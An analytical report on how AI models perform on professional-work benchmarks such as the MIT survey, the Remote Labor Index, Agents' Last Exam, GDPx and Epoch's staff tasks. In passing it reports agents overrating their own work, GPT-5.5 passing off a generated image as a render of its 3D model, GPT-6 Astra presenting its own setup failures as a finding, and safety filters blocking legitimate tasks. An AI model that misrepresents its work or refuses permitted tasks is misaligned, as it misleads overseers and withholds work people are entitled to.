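The MIT researchers tested several explanations for why their curve was flatter than METR's. One was that pooling the models had flattened it, so they fitted a separate curve for each model. With few exceptions, these were not systematically steeper than the pooled curve, and even the steepest were much flatter than METR's. Allowing for differences between occupations made the overall slope even flatter, at −0.17.

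When the researchers removed METR's shortest tasks, the slope of its curve changed only from −1.08 to −0.99. So the tasks that take a few seconds, on which AI hardly ever fails, explain little of the curve's steepness.

Errors in the workers' time estimates are harder to dismiss. Such errors flatten the slope because some tasks recorded as long are actually short, and vice versa. In a simulation, the researchers assumed a true slope of −1.08, added random errors to the reported durations and re-estimated the slope. It flattened to −0.27 only when the typical error was a factor of 5.5, which they consider implausibly large.

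That test is probably too easy to pass. It treats the reported durations as correct and adds new errors to them, but the reports already include the workers' mistakes, so part of their variation is noise. If three quarters of the variation (strictly, the variance of the logarithms) is noise, the slope shrinks to a quarter. Given how widely the reported durations vary, a typical error of about 2.4 would be enough to cause this.

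This figure is plausible. METR found that 80% of its researchers' estimates were within a factor of four of the true length, which corresponds to a typical error of about a factor of two. Errors of that size would roughly halve the survey's slope, so the true slope might be closer to −0.5. Individual errors mostly cancel out in the averages for the 22 job families, and a line through those averages also has a slope of about −0.5, although the families differ in more than task length.

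Measurement error is still unlikely to explain the whole gap. For the true slope to be −1.08, the true durations of about two thirds of the tasks would have to fall between 1.3 and 6 hours. That range seems too narrow for a survey whose tasks run from restaurant bills to week-long planning projects.

Mertens and colleagues favour the explanation that the work itself is different. In their theoretical model, an answer fails if the AI makes one fatal mistake in a chain of dependent steps, and the slope is steep when longer tasks have much longer chains. Software often works like this because one wrong line can stop a program from running, whereas a training plan with one weak section may still be usable.

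The survey's format probably makes the slope flatter too. In one scenario, which a rater estimated would take a week, a training specialist has to design a nine-month programme for future managers. The AI only has to describe the programme in up to 700 words. It doesn't have to reconcile the budget with real invoices or discover that two shifts can't attend, which is where a long project can go wrong. The slope might have been steeper if the survey had asked for the finished work. On GDPval, where AI had to deliver complete files, win rates fell steadily once tasks took longer than two hours.

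Mertens and colleagues argue that the word limit should have had the opposite effect, because a short answer is least adequate for a long task. They also point out that 84% of the answers were under 600 words. Both points are reasonable, but the instructions for writing the scenarios also required that three pages be enough for a high-quality answer, so the survey had already left out work that takes more than three pages to show.

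### What the survey leaves out

Several design choices probably raise the success rates. The models received all the information they needed and didn't have to open documents, use software or respond to feedback. The survey also includes only tasks that GPT-4 classified as ones a language model would speed up, which excluded about 37% of O*NET's tasks.

GPT-5 wrote the scenarios and was also one of the models tested. It may have produced tidy, fully specified problems, which language models handle well, although the raters' realism check should have removed the least realistic ones.

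The success rates also don't measure cost. Mertens and colleagues note that fitting AI into a company's systems can be expensive, especially for small firms. Mertens told Murray that the rates should not be read as the share of tasks that companies can or should automate today.

These restrictions affect the measured success rates more clearly than the yearly gain. If supplying all the information helps every model equally, the success rates would be too high but the yearly gain would be about right. But if newer models have improved most at finding information and using tools, as their developers intended, a text-only survey would miss much of their progress. The newest models in the data, including GPT-5, date from August 2025, before much of the growth in software horizons described earlier.

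### The projection for 2030

If the trend continues, frontier models would produce usable answers to most of the survey's tasks 88% to 97% of the time by 2030, with the lower figure for the longest tasks. The range is 85% to 96% for average-worker quality and 78% to 91% for superior quality. The preliminary version projected 80% to 95% by 2029 for usable answers. At 93%, roughly what the July equation gives for a median task at the start of 2030, about one answer in 14 would still need at least some editing, and someone would have to check the answers to find it.

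The projection extends six quarters of data by more than four years. It assumes that the log-odds keep rising by 0.411 a year and that the slope stays the same. The published confidence bands reflect only the statistical uncertainty in the yearly gain, not the much larger uncertainty about whether the trend will continue. A different mathematical curve gave similar results, which slightly supports the projection.

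Mertens and colleagues consider the projection an upper bound, because computing power may become too expensive to keep expanding at the same pace, and progress in chips and algorithms may slow. These are plausible reasons for caution, but "upper bound" is too strong, because the data end before the most recent models and AI systems could speed up progress by doing more of the work of AI research.

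The July equation implies a success rate of about 80% for frontier models on a median-length task at the end of 2026. The researchers could test that prediction with their existing scenarios and rating system, without waiting until 2030 to check the trend.

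## The Remote Labor Index: freelance projects judged as a client would

The Remote Labor Index requires finished work, whereas the MIT survey asked for short written answers. The Center for AI Safety, an American organisation that warns about the risks of AI, and the data company Scale AI published it in October 2025. It consists of 240 projects that professionals had already completed, mostly for paying clients. An AI agent gets the brief and the input files, and people compare its work with the professional's. At launch, the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects, far below the scores on GDPval, but by November 2026 the top score had reached 41.3%.

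### How the projects were collected and judged

Mazeika and colleagues recruited 358 freelancers on Upwork and paid them an average of $41 for each sample of past work. They collected 550 projects and discarded more than half, for reasons such as missing material or a need to talk to the client. A few dozen projects in the final set came from other sources, mostly work the researchers found online. The set covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories, including video, architecture, game development, audio and data analysis.

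The projects took people more than 6,000 hours and cost about $144,000. The average project took 29 hours, but half took 11.5 hours or less, and the median price was $200. The totals imply an hourly rate of roughly $24, so the human standard is probably a competent, affordable freelancer rather than a leading specialist.

Three evaluators judge each deliverable, and the majority decides. To pass, the AI's work must satisfy the brief as well as the professional's version does, and a reasonable client must be willing to accept it. If the professional's version has a minor flaw, evaluators forgive a similar flaw in the AI's. At launch, evaluators took an average of 11 minutes per project and could stop as soon as they found a flaw that made the work unusable.

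The comparison isn't blind, because evaluators use the professional's version as a reference. They are also warned about typical AI mistakes during training, which may make them stricter with AI than GDPval's graders were.

Evaluators agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, but two people who each passed 3% of projects at random would also agree about 94% of the time. The same caveat applies to agreement about GDPval's weakest models. Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement to fall as AI work improved.

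They also rechecked every deliverable that passed, and checked a random sample of 50 comparisons for good work that evaluators had wrongly rejected. They found none, but a sample of 50 can't rule out an error rate of up to 5.8%. At that rate, the true score at launch would have been about 8% instead of 2.5%. There is no sign that this happened, but when nearly every deliverable fails, even a low rate of wrong rejections can change the score a lot.

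### What went wrong with a floor plan and a ring

In one project, a client wants a flat redesigned. The client supplies a scanned floor plan, photographs of the bathroom and some extra measurements, and asks for three bathroom designs and six furniture layouts. Each bathroom design needs at least three realistic images, a sheet of materials and the 3D model used to make the images. For the chosen furniture layout, the client wants separate plans for lighting, electrical outlets, floor finishes and toilet installation. The complete order comes to more than 25 files.

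The files also have to be consistent. If the agent moves a wall in the floor plan, it has to make the same change in the 3D model, the images and the lighting plan. The original plan is in metric units and the furniture layouts must be in feet and inches, so the agent also has to convert the measurements correctly.

In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* compared three newer models on this project. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of the bathroom, but it had made the picture with an image generator rather than from its 3D model, which was a crude, misshapen block without surface textures. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 produced the most accurate floor plan and the most detailed 3D model of the three, but a client still would not have accepted its work.

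Fable 5 came closer on a jewellery project. The client wanted the emerald-cut stone in an existing engagement ring replaced with a marquise cut, which is pointed at both ends, and needed a new 3D model and realistic images in rose and yellow gold. Fable 5's ring looked much better than those from earlier AI systems, but the Center for AI Safety considered the prongs that hold the stone unprofessional because they were simple rounded shapes.

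### From 2.5% to 41.3% in a year

The table shows how the best scores rose. The last column converts each percentage into a number of projects.

| System | Reported | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with Claude Cowork | Before July 2026 | 4.17% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 8.3% | 20 |
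| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | 15.8% | 38 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (listed as "Gemini Argon 4") | November 2026 | 17.1% | 41 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | November 2026 | 17.9% | 43 |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | 20.8% | 50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | November 2026 | 21.3% | 51 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 41.3% | 99 |

The scores up to July are on the leaderboard in Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. The November scores come second-hand from Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), a Dutch news article that reproduces the top five from the 10 November leaderboard. All five percentages correspond to whole numbers of projects out of 240, as genuine scores should, but the 41.3% still deserves more caution than the July figures.

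Mazeika and colleagues say they calculate scores from 230 private projects and publish the other ten as examples. But a score of 2.5% is exactly six projects out of 240, and no whole number of projects out of 230 gives that score, so the scores apparently include the public examples. Even if a model had trained on all ten, this could raise its score by only about four percentage points.

According to Welingelichte Kringen, the Center for AI Safety says that the score doubles every three months. The increase from 2.5% to 41.3% fits this, at four doublings in a little over a year. But the first score is based on six successes, so the system's true success rate could have been anywhere from about 1% to 5%. This puts the doubling time between about two and a half and four months. The estimate also depends on one model, Fable 5.2, without which the best score would be 21.3% and the doubling time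 about four months.

The starting date is debatable because Manus, the agent with the top score at launch, had produced most of its work in June 2025. Measured from June, the score doubled about every four months, although newer systems such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did no better than Manus in October. The doubling has to stop soon, because two more doublings from 41.3% would take the score past 100%.

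### Tools, budgets and an interrupted run

The agents also had far more time and money in 2026 than at launch. In 2025, computer-use agents' sessions ended after an hour by default, and a deliverable cost $2.34 to produce on average and $30 at most. By July 2026, agents had up to 24 hours per project and a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5, whose tokens (the units of text AI companies charge for) cost more.

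They also had better tools. The Center for AI Safety ran each model in its own company's coding agent, Claude Code or Codex CLI, and let it see the screen, click and type. The agents worked on a Linux desktop with more than 30 professional programs, plus a powerful graphics processor for projects that needed one. At launch, such computer-use tools had seemed to make results worse, since GPT-5 completed four projects from the command line but only two when it could use a desktop.

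A critic agent may also have helped. It opened the finished files, took screenshots and checked the work against the brief as a demanding client would. The first agent then revised the work until the critic approved it or the budget ran out. The Center for AI Safety added the critic because agents tend to overrate their own work, and found that it improved the results.

The July post doesn't report results for an older model in the new setup, so it doesn't show how much of the rise from 4.17% came from better models. The model clearly matters, since Fable 5 completed nearly twice as many projects as Opus 4.8 with the same kind of scaffold. But Fable 5 also had three times the budget, which may explain part of the gap, although its higher prices offset some of that advantage.

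Fable 5's run was also incomplete at first. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports a score of 16.1%. According to *AI打工大排行* (2026), by the Chinese outlet 新智元, US export controls had interrupted the test after 218 of the 240 projects. The missing projects were spread evenly across fields and difficulty levels, and if Fable 5 had failed them all, its score would have been 14.6%. Its later score of 15.8% is consistent with three successes among the missing 22, so the interruption made little difference.

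Much less is known about the conditions behind the 41.3%. Welingelichte Kringen mentions the 24-hour limit and a budget for each project, but not the budget's size. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), dated one day before the leaderboard, announces lower prices and up to 30% faster output than Fable 5.1, so the same budget and time limit would allow more work. It also claims better vision, which could help an agent notice a misplaced wall or an ugly prong. It is unclear whether these changes can explain a rise from 43 completed projects to 99 between two versions of the same model, and an independent repeat of the test would be valuable.

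If every project had used Fable 5's full $150 budget, each accepted deliverable would have cost about $950, including the failed attempts, which is more than the average freelance price of $633. At Fable 5.2's success rate, the same budget would work out to about $360 per accepted deliverable. The actual AI costs were lower because the Center for AI Safety chose budgets that most projects would not exhaust, but they exclude the time people spend finding out which deliverables are usable.

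### Audio succeeds and architecture fails

Mazeika and colleagues describe which kinds of work succeeded but do not give an automation rate for each category. Such rates would have meant little at launch, when the six agents produced only about 25 acceptable deliverables between them. They would still be imprecise, because each category averages ten projects. A model that completed four out of ten would have a margin of error of about 30 percentage points.

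The early successes were mostly in audio, images, writing and data collection. Agents made sound effects for a retro video game, separated a singer's voice from the accompaniment and added intro and outro music to voice recordings. Manus produced two acceptable Halloween adverts for a food company. Agents also wrote reports and programmed interactive charts. In most of these projects, the client receives one file or a few simple ones, and current AI systems are good at producing text and pictures.

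The failures were often basic. In an analysis of roughly 400 evaluations from the launch, 46% of deliverables were of poor quality, 36% were incomplete, 18% had corrupted or unusable files and 15% were inconsistent. Some had several of these problems. One agent delivered eight seconds of video when the client wanted eight minutes. In other projects, a house looked different from one view to the next, or a floor plan did not match the client's sketch. Mazeika and colleagues trace many failures to agents' inability to check their own work, especially in architecture, games and websites, where checking means looking at the result or trying it out.

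Agents' difficulty checking their work is also one reason some programming projects fail here, even though AI does so well on software benchmarks. One brief asks for a browser game in which players combine falling objects, with realistic bouncing, controls that work on both phones and computers, and relaxing music. An agent can write all the code without knowing whether the game is fun or how it looks during play. Several agents delivered games that worked but looked amateurish.

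Welingelichte Kringen gives a similar account for November 2026, with audio, images, reports and data as the strongest areas and projects with many linked files as the hardest. But its list of successes closely matches Scale Labs' description from the launch, so it is weak evidence about Fable 5.2, whose 99 completed projects probably include much more than sound effects and logos.

### Why a time horizon does not fit

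Once scores had risen above a few percent, the Center for AI Safety tried to calculate time horizons. It grouped the projects by how long the professionals had taken to complete them and compared each model's success rate across the groups. The rates did not fall as projects got longer, and some rose slightly.

A time horizon makes no sense for such data. If Fable 5 succeeds on 15.8% of projects with a typical length of 11.5 hours, METR's usual slope of 0.6 per doubling would give it a 50% horizon of about an hour and 40 minutes. A slope of 0.1 would give less than half a second, because a flatter curve reaches 50% only at much shorter lengths. With a slope of zero, the curve never reaches 50%. If success rises with length, the formula gives a length above which the AI usually succeeds.

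The Center for AI Safety says that whether AI can do a project depends more on the kind of work than on how long it takes a person. Current AI still can't transcribe a piece of music, which can be quick for a skilled musician, but a model may need only minutes for a digital illustration that takes a person hours.

Length could still matter within each kind of work. In a hypothetical example, AI succeeds on 60% of short and 40% of long illustration projects, and on 10% of short and 5% of long architecture projects. If illustration makes up a fifth of the short projects but half of the long ones, and architecture makes up the rest, the overall success rate is 20% for short projects and 22.5% for long ones. Success falls with length in both fields but rises slightly in the combined data. Separate curves by field would show whether this is happening, but ten projects per category are too few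 to draw them.

The data make a slope as steep as METR's unlikely for the index as a whole. With a slope of 0.6 and an overall success rate near Fable 5's, about 38% of three-hour projects would succeed but only 5% of 48-hour projects, a difference that should be visible even in small groups. A slope as gentle as the one in the MIT survey would give 18% and 14%, a difference that chance could easily hide. The professionals' reported times are missing for 16% of projects and often rounded, and errors in them would flatten the measured slope further.

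The result therefore fits the MIT survey better than METR's software tests. It also agrees with METR's finding that the price of a software job on Upwork did not predict whether AI would succeed at it. This means that a doubling of the automation rate is different from a doubling of a time horizon, even when both take about three months.

### The automated judge that overrated newer models

Human evaluation is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety built an AI judge to see whether it could do the job. The judge opened the AI's and the professional's files in real applications, inspected them and decided whether a client would accept the AI's work. The researchers adjusted a single threshold until the judge accepted about 3% of the work of four older models, in line with the 3.3% that human evaluators had accepted. They then gave it the work of two newer models it had not seen:

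| Model | Human evaluators | Automated judge | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four older models combined | 3.3% | About 3% | None |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% | 2.9 times |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% | 2.3 times |

The judge accepted 43 of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted only 15, so at least 28 of the judge's acceptances were wrong by the human standard. Reasonable changes to the threshold did not fix this. The judge still ranked the models in nearly the same order as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 is perfect agreement). It is therefore useful for ranking models but not for measuring how often they succeed.

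The Center for AI Safety argues that judging a project requires the same skills as doing it. For example, GPT-5.5's fake bathroom picture fools a judge that looks only at images. To detect the fake, the judge has to open the 3D model in the right program and inspect the shapes, and AI agents are still weak at operating such programs.

The threshold may be part of the problem. A judge can reject most older work by noticing corrupt files or missing parts, but a threshold that works for these obvious failures may be too lenient when the remaining faults are subtle. The critic agent could have made this worse, because the newer models could revise their work until another AI approved it. Their remaining mistakes therefore presumably included some that AI systems tend to miss.

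An automated leaderboard would have shown a sixfold improvement between the older models and the two newer ones, when the real improvement was about twofold. Human evaluators can also miss subtle mistakes, especially when they have only 20 minutes to judge a project that took a professional days. Mazeika and colleagues expected evaluations to need more time and more experienced evaluators as AI work improved. This concern matters more for Fable 5.2's 99 accepted projects than it did for Manus's six.

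### Missing kinds of work and a high bar

The index covers remote freelance work, mostly from one platform, so even a perfect score would not mean AI could do every remote job. Mazeika and colleagues left out work that requires a team or conversations with clients, such as project management and tutoring. They also excluded work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking.

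Other exclusions lowered AI's scores at launch. None of Upwork's four writing categories is in the final set, partly because AI could already do many content-writing projects. If writing made up a tenth of all freelance projects and AI could complete half of those writing projects, including them would have raised the best score at launch from 2.5% to about 7%. Excluding writing makes the index better at tracking future progress but worse at estimating how much freelance work AI could already do.

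The lack of dialogue can also count against AI. Agents had instructions not to ask questions, and the client never sends the work back for changes. A real client might have asked Fable 5 for better prongs and received an acceptable ring an hour later. But real clients sometimes change the brief halfway through, and the index does not test how agents cope with that.

The pass-or-fail standard doesn't show progress on work that isn't yet good enough, so evaluators also compared AI systems directly with each other. At launch, the resulting ratings implied that evaluators would prefer Manus's work to that of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro about 64% of the time, although both systems failed more than 97% of projects.

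A high standard can also make steady progress look sudden. Suppose the quality of an AI system's work varies from project to project along a bell curve, and the client's standard stays fixed. If average quality is two standard deviations below that standard, about 2% of projects pass. An improvement of one standard deviation raises that to 16%, and a second raises it to 50%. In percentage points, the top score rose four times as fast between July and November 2026 as it had between launch and July. Under the bell-curve assumption, average quality rose only 1.7 times as fast, and nearly all of that acceleration depends on Fable 5.2.

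## Long professional tasks in which the agent must find its own information

In the Remote Labor Index, the agent receives a brief and the accompanying files. Much professional work starts earlier, with finding out which documents matter, which figures are right and what the person asking needs. GDPval omits this stage because its requests contain the full context. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* (2025) observed that models did best under those conditions and seemed weaker in occupations that involve working out what a client wants.

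The simplest way to find information is to look up a figure, and the best models are now fairly reliable at this when there is one right answer. In one assignment from AA-AnalystAgent, a test by Artificial Analysis, a model has to use expenditure reports from California's Medicaid programme to work out how much the programme spends on medical transport. According to IBTimes UK, OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the test's questions correctly on all five attempts. If every question were equally hard, a model would need to be right about 91% of the time on each attempt to get that score.

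Longer assignments also require decisions. For example, an agent preparing a company valuation might find two revenue figures, one in the annual report and one in a later correction. Before valuing the company, it has to notice the conflict, choose a figure and judge whether the difference matters. If it chooses the wrong figure, the result can be useless even if the rest of the work has no errors.

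Three groups each published a test of work like this in 2026: a team led from the University of California, Berkeley; the research firm SemiAnalysis; and Epoch AI. All three report low scores, but a low score does not mean the same thing on every test.

### Agents' Last Exam

Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) built Agents' Last Exam with more than 250 experts and released it in June. They grouped occupations that use similar software into 55 subfields and 13 industry clusters, leaving out sectors whose core work is not digital. The collection had 1,490 tasks at launch. About a tenth are public, and the rest stay private so that AI companies can't train on them.

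The tasks come from completed projects that took experts days or weeks. For each project, engineers set up a virtual computer with the right software and hid the expert's finished work. The agent gets a description and the input files, and can use both the command line and the screen for up to five hours.

A program grades most of the work by comparing it with the expert's. Many tasks have a gate, a basic condition the work must meet to earn any credit. For example, when the agent writes instructions for a cutting machine, the program can first check whether the tool would collide with anything. If it would, the work scores zero. Otherwise, the score depends on how closely the finished surface matches the reference.

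This approach limits which tasks the test can include. Sun and colleagues say they would reject "Design an RPG game with monsters" because nobody could check the result objectively, but would accept a request to reproduce an existing game in a particular program. The second task is much easier to grade, and the agent still has to study the original and work out how to rebuild it, but it doesn't have to decide what would make a good game.

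The tasks fall into three tiers. The table shows results at launch for several combinations of model and scaffold. In each cell, the first number is the share of tasks completed in full and the second is the average score with partial credit.

| Scaffold and model | Near-Term (67 tasks) | Full-Spectrum (55 tasks) | Last-Exam (38 tasks) | All tasks, completed in full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 38.1% / 64.7% | 22.7% / 36.0% | 0% / 11.2% | 24.0% |
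| ALE-Claw, GPT-5.5 | 32.8% / 67.4% | 23.6% / 41.1% | 2.6% / 12.8% | 23.0% |
| Claude Code, Claude Fable 5 | 34.3% / 63.4% | 20.9% / 34.1% | 0% / 5.2% | 22.0% |
| Cursor, Claude Opus 4.7 | 29.9% / 61.2% | 20.0% / 37.6% | 2.6% / 11.4% | 20.4% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 26.9% / 60.2% | 10.9% / 27.5% | 0% / 5.2% | 15.8% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.9% / 54.3% | 12.7% / 29.1% | 0% / 10.0% | 13.2% |

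The paper's most quoted figure, an average full pass rate below 1%, applies only to the hardest tier. Four of the 15 mainstream combinations each completed one of the 38 tasks in that tier, and the other 11 completed none, for an average of 0.7%. The best combination completed 24% of all 152 public tasks.

The tiers also seem to reflect how well AI did. Sun and colleagues describe the Near-Term tasks as ones that current agents can partly complete, and the Last-Exam tasks as ones on which most agents never get a full pass. The near-zero result on the hardest tier is therefore partly due to how the researchers sorted the tasks. The Full-Spectrum tier, where the best result was 23.6%, is a better guide to professional work in general because it includes at least one task from every subfield.

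Systems can rank differently on partial credit than on full passes. On the Near-Term tier, ALE-Claw, a simple scaffold that the researchers built, earned more partial credit with GPT-5.5 than Codex did, but completed fewer tasks. An employer who wants finished work would prefer Codex, while one who plans to correct the results anyway might prefer ALE-Claw.

The scaffold can make a large difference. Claude Opus 4.7 completed 31 of the 152 tasks in Cursor, a commercial coding tool, but only 20 in Anthropic's own tool, Claude Code. Overall, though, the choice of model mattered about three times as much as the choice of scaffold.

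### Why agents failed

Sun and colleagues sorted the failures of Opus 4.7 in Claude Code by cause. In about three quarters, the agent had misunderstood the task or chosen the wrong approach. The researchers conclude that agents mainly lack specialist knowledge rather than the ability to carry out a plan.

For 34% of the public tasks, the main tool professionals use is a program with a graphical interface, but most agents rarely used one and wrote scripts instead. The researchers see this as another sign that agents lack knowledge, since an agent that doesn't know how an architect works will resort to code.

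But an agent might also choose a script because it is bad at operating the professional program. Its failure would then count as a wrong approach, even though the real problem was computer use. If agents mostly lack knowledge, each field may need its own training, but if they mostly struggle with computer use, improving that skill could raise scores in many fields at once.

### What the scores since June show

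The most recent results come from OpenAI, which has a commercial interest in them. IBTimes UK reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's partial-credit score in November was 5.5 percentage points above Claude Fable 5.2's and 5.2 points above GPT-6 Astra's. These gaps don't show how many tasks any of the models completed in full or, as with GDPval v2, how much the models have improved since June.

The comparison covers 122 tasks for GPT-6.2 Astra but only 113 for Fable 5.2, because the leaderboard excluded nine tasks on which a fallback model was used. This probably doesn't explain Astra's 5.5-point lead. Full marks on all nine would have closed the gap only if Fable's average on the other 113 was below about 25%.

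OpenAI's comparison may leave out the hardest tier. It covers 122 tasks, and at launch the two easier tiers had 67 and 55 tasks, which also adds up to 122. If the hardest tier is missing, OpenAI's scores would be higher than scores for the full public set. The match could be a coincidence, since the public tasks are meant to change over time.

*Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, a late November newsletter post by thezvi, describes OpenAI's charts as somewhat selected and points out that Anthropic's models reach similar top scores in most of them, though at a much higher price. The post calls Astra very good at extremely hard problems but poor at working out what the user wanted. That is one writer's impression, but it concerns the ability that distinguishes these tests from GDPval.

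### GDPx

SemiAnalysis released GDPx on 2 November 2026. It has 206 tasks in 11 domains: chip design, hardware design, software engineering, cybersecurity, biology, materials science, finance, quantitative trading, law, AI alignment, and recursive self-improvement (using AI to improve AI).

Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) chose these fields for *GDPx* because they expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from them. They deliberately left out government, real estate and insurance, and consider it a mistake to choose domains by share of GDP or from O*NET, as GDPval and Agents' Last Exam did. Their selection is reasonable for tracking the most advanced uses of AI, but it makes GDPx a poor guide to work in general. Government, for example, was one of the sectors where AI came closest to professionals on GDPval.

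At launch, Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score:

| Model | GDPx score, early November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 12.0% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 10.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 9.6% |
| Muse Wonder Full | 9.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 8.5% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.4% |

These figures come from the leaderboard on the test's website, SemiAnalysis' *GDPx*. If the score is the share of tasks solved, Opus 5.5 solved about 25 of the 206, and first and third place are only about five tasks apart. Each score would have a margin of error of around four percentage points, so the order of the leading models is uncertain.

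The scores differed a lot by domain. Opus 5.5 led in quantitative trading, hardware design and chip design. GPT-6 Astra led in materials science and, by a clear margin, in recursive self-improvement. Gemini 4 Carbon led in biology and, narrowly, in software engineering. In law and finance, nearly every model scored zero.

Each domain has only about 19 tasks on average, and a model that scores zero on 19 tasks could still have a true success rate of up to about 15% on similar work. The zeros also lower the overall scores. If every domain counts equally and Opus 5.5 scored zero in both law and finance, it averaged 14.7% in the other nine.

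Some low scores reflect what AI companies allow their models to do. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra have safety classifiers, filters that can block requests that look dangerous. Kan and colleagues say these filters sometimes interfered with tasks in cyber security, biology and alignment, and lowered both models' overall scores. They attribute Gemini 4 Carbon's lead in biology to its probably weaker filters. In cyber security, Meta's Muse Wonder Full was the best model available by a clear margin.

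Scores that count refusals as failures are misleading measures of how close AI is to experts, because a model that refuses a task may be able to do it. A change in a company's safety policy could also look like a change in ability. However, a customer who wants help with a security audit may not care whether the model is unwilling or unable to do it.

Another reason for caution is that SemiAnalysis got the tasks from 14 companies that specialise in this kind of data. Kan and colleagues credit the recent improvement in specialised tests to start-ups that build training environments, the simulated tasks on which AI companies train their models. These companies know their fields and are probably better than a general research group at writing hard, realistic tasks. But a firm that sells training material for legal work benefits if a prominent test shows that AI is bad at legal work. AI companies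 may also have bought similar tasks from the same suppliers, which would help their models in some domains and not in others.

According to SemiAnalysis, three companies supplied the chip design tasks and two supplied the materials science tasks, but each of the other nine domains has a single supplier. The zero in law therefore depends entirely on one firm's idea of a suitable task, and the zero in finance on another's. If one supplier wrote harder tasks or stricter checks, its domain would look further from expert level even if AI were equally good in every domain.

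The 12% was the best score at launch, but *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reported on 26 November that GPT-6.2 Astra had taken the lead. Kan and colleagues nevertheless call the model bad at software engineering. A model can evidently have the best average across the 11 domains and still be weak in the one that AI companies have worked on most.

### Epoch AI's test on its own work

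Epoch AI tested AI more directly by trying to give it the work of Epoch's own staff. The idea began with one researcher, Anson Ho, who tried to automate his job in February 2026. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, he suggested choosing tasks that people do regularly and checking periodically how much AI has improved at them. AI failed all the tasks he tried, though he expected this to change by the end of the decade.

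The larger test, published in October, had 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the design of research projects. Each of six models received about the same context a new employee would get, along with its own workspace and Google account (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had one attempt per task and no human help.

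In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Epoch graded AI models' work against checklists of what it expects from employees. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the items on average. A score of 100% on a task would mean that Epoch could safely leave it to AI.

Despite the 65% result, Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of these deliverables if an employee had submitted it. Hong and colleagues also warn that the remaining 35% may contain the hardest items. For example, models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could run.

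A checklist might deduct only a few points for a missing item, even when the omission makes the result misleading. For example, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on several AI models and set the output length limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about what the models could do. The experiment looked complete, but anyone who relied on it would have drawn a false conclusion from a mistake in the setup.

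In another task, models had to design a chart, given many examples of Epoch's style. Fable 5.1 put too much information in its chart, while an Epoch designer given the same task made a clean, simple one. Models generally did better on well-defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks where they had to pick up a pattern from examples or interpret results. Models with freely available weights struggled even with the well-defined tasks.

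Epoch removed one task before the final test because AI had become good enough at it. Fable 5.1 can usually make a basic chart in one try, and Epoch has partly automated that step. A full score on the removed task would have raised the average only from 65% to about 68%. But if Epoch keeps dropping tasks once AI can do them, the average could stay near 65% for years while AI takes over more of the work. The number of retired tasks would then be a better measure of progress.

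In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the two newest from Anthropic and OpenAI. None met the standard for employees, not even the two with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

Epoch's test is small, so its October result could easily be bad luck and doesn't clearly conflict with the Remote Labor Index. Fable 5.1 completed 17.9% of the Index's freelance projects. With the same chance of success on each of Epoch's 11 tasks, it would fail all of them about one time in nine. Fable 5.2 completed 41.3% of the freelance projects, and at that rate it would fail all 11 tasks less than 1% of the time. If it failed every task in November and the set was about as large, the two tests' results for this model conflict.

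Such a disagreement would not be very surprising, because a freelance client needs one acceptable file, while an Epoch employee has to know the organisation's standards and notice when a result doesn't make sense. Epoch's staff may also be harder to please than a typical client, because they were judging whether AI could do their own jobs.

### The order of domains depends on the test

These tests often disagree about which fields AI does well in, which suggests that they measure different things. The next table compares Agents' Last Exam with the MIT survey. Their percentages are on different scales, so only the order within each column is meaningful.

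| Field | MIT survey, usable answers | Agents' Last Exam, average partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| Agriculture | 68.0% | About 55–85% |
| Education | 61.0% | Below 25% |
| Computing and mathematics | 55.6% | About 55–85% |
| Business and finance | 55.6% | About 50–55% |
| Law | 49.8% | About 50–55% |

AI does much better in education than in law in the MIT survey, but education is its weakest field on Agents' Last Exam. Computing and mathematics is near the bottom of the survey's 22 job families but near the top of Agents' Last Exam. Agriculture is the only field where AI does well on both, but the survey has just 175 ratings for it.

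The Agents' Last Exam figures are averages for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, which had similar strengths and weaknesses. Sun and colleagues suggest that AI companies train models to use tools mostly on coding-related work. This could explain much of the difference, because models in the MIT survey had no tools and only had to produce text. A model that can write a good lesson plan may still be unable to build the course materials in the software a teacher uses.

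Chance also explains some of the differences between clusters, because the 152 public tasks are spread over 13 of them, an average of about 12 each. If scores within a cluster typically vary by 40 points, the margin of error on its average is about 23 points. That is too large to say with confidence that law and computing differ, but education's position at the bottom is harder to attribute to chance.

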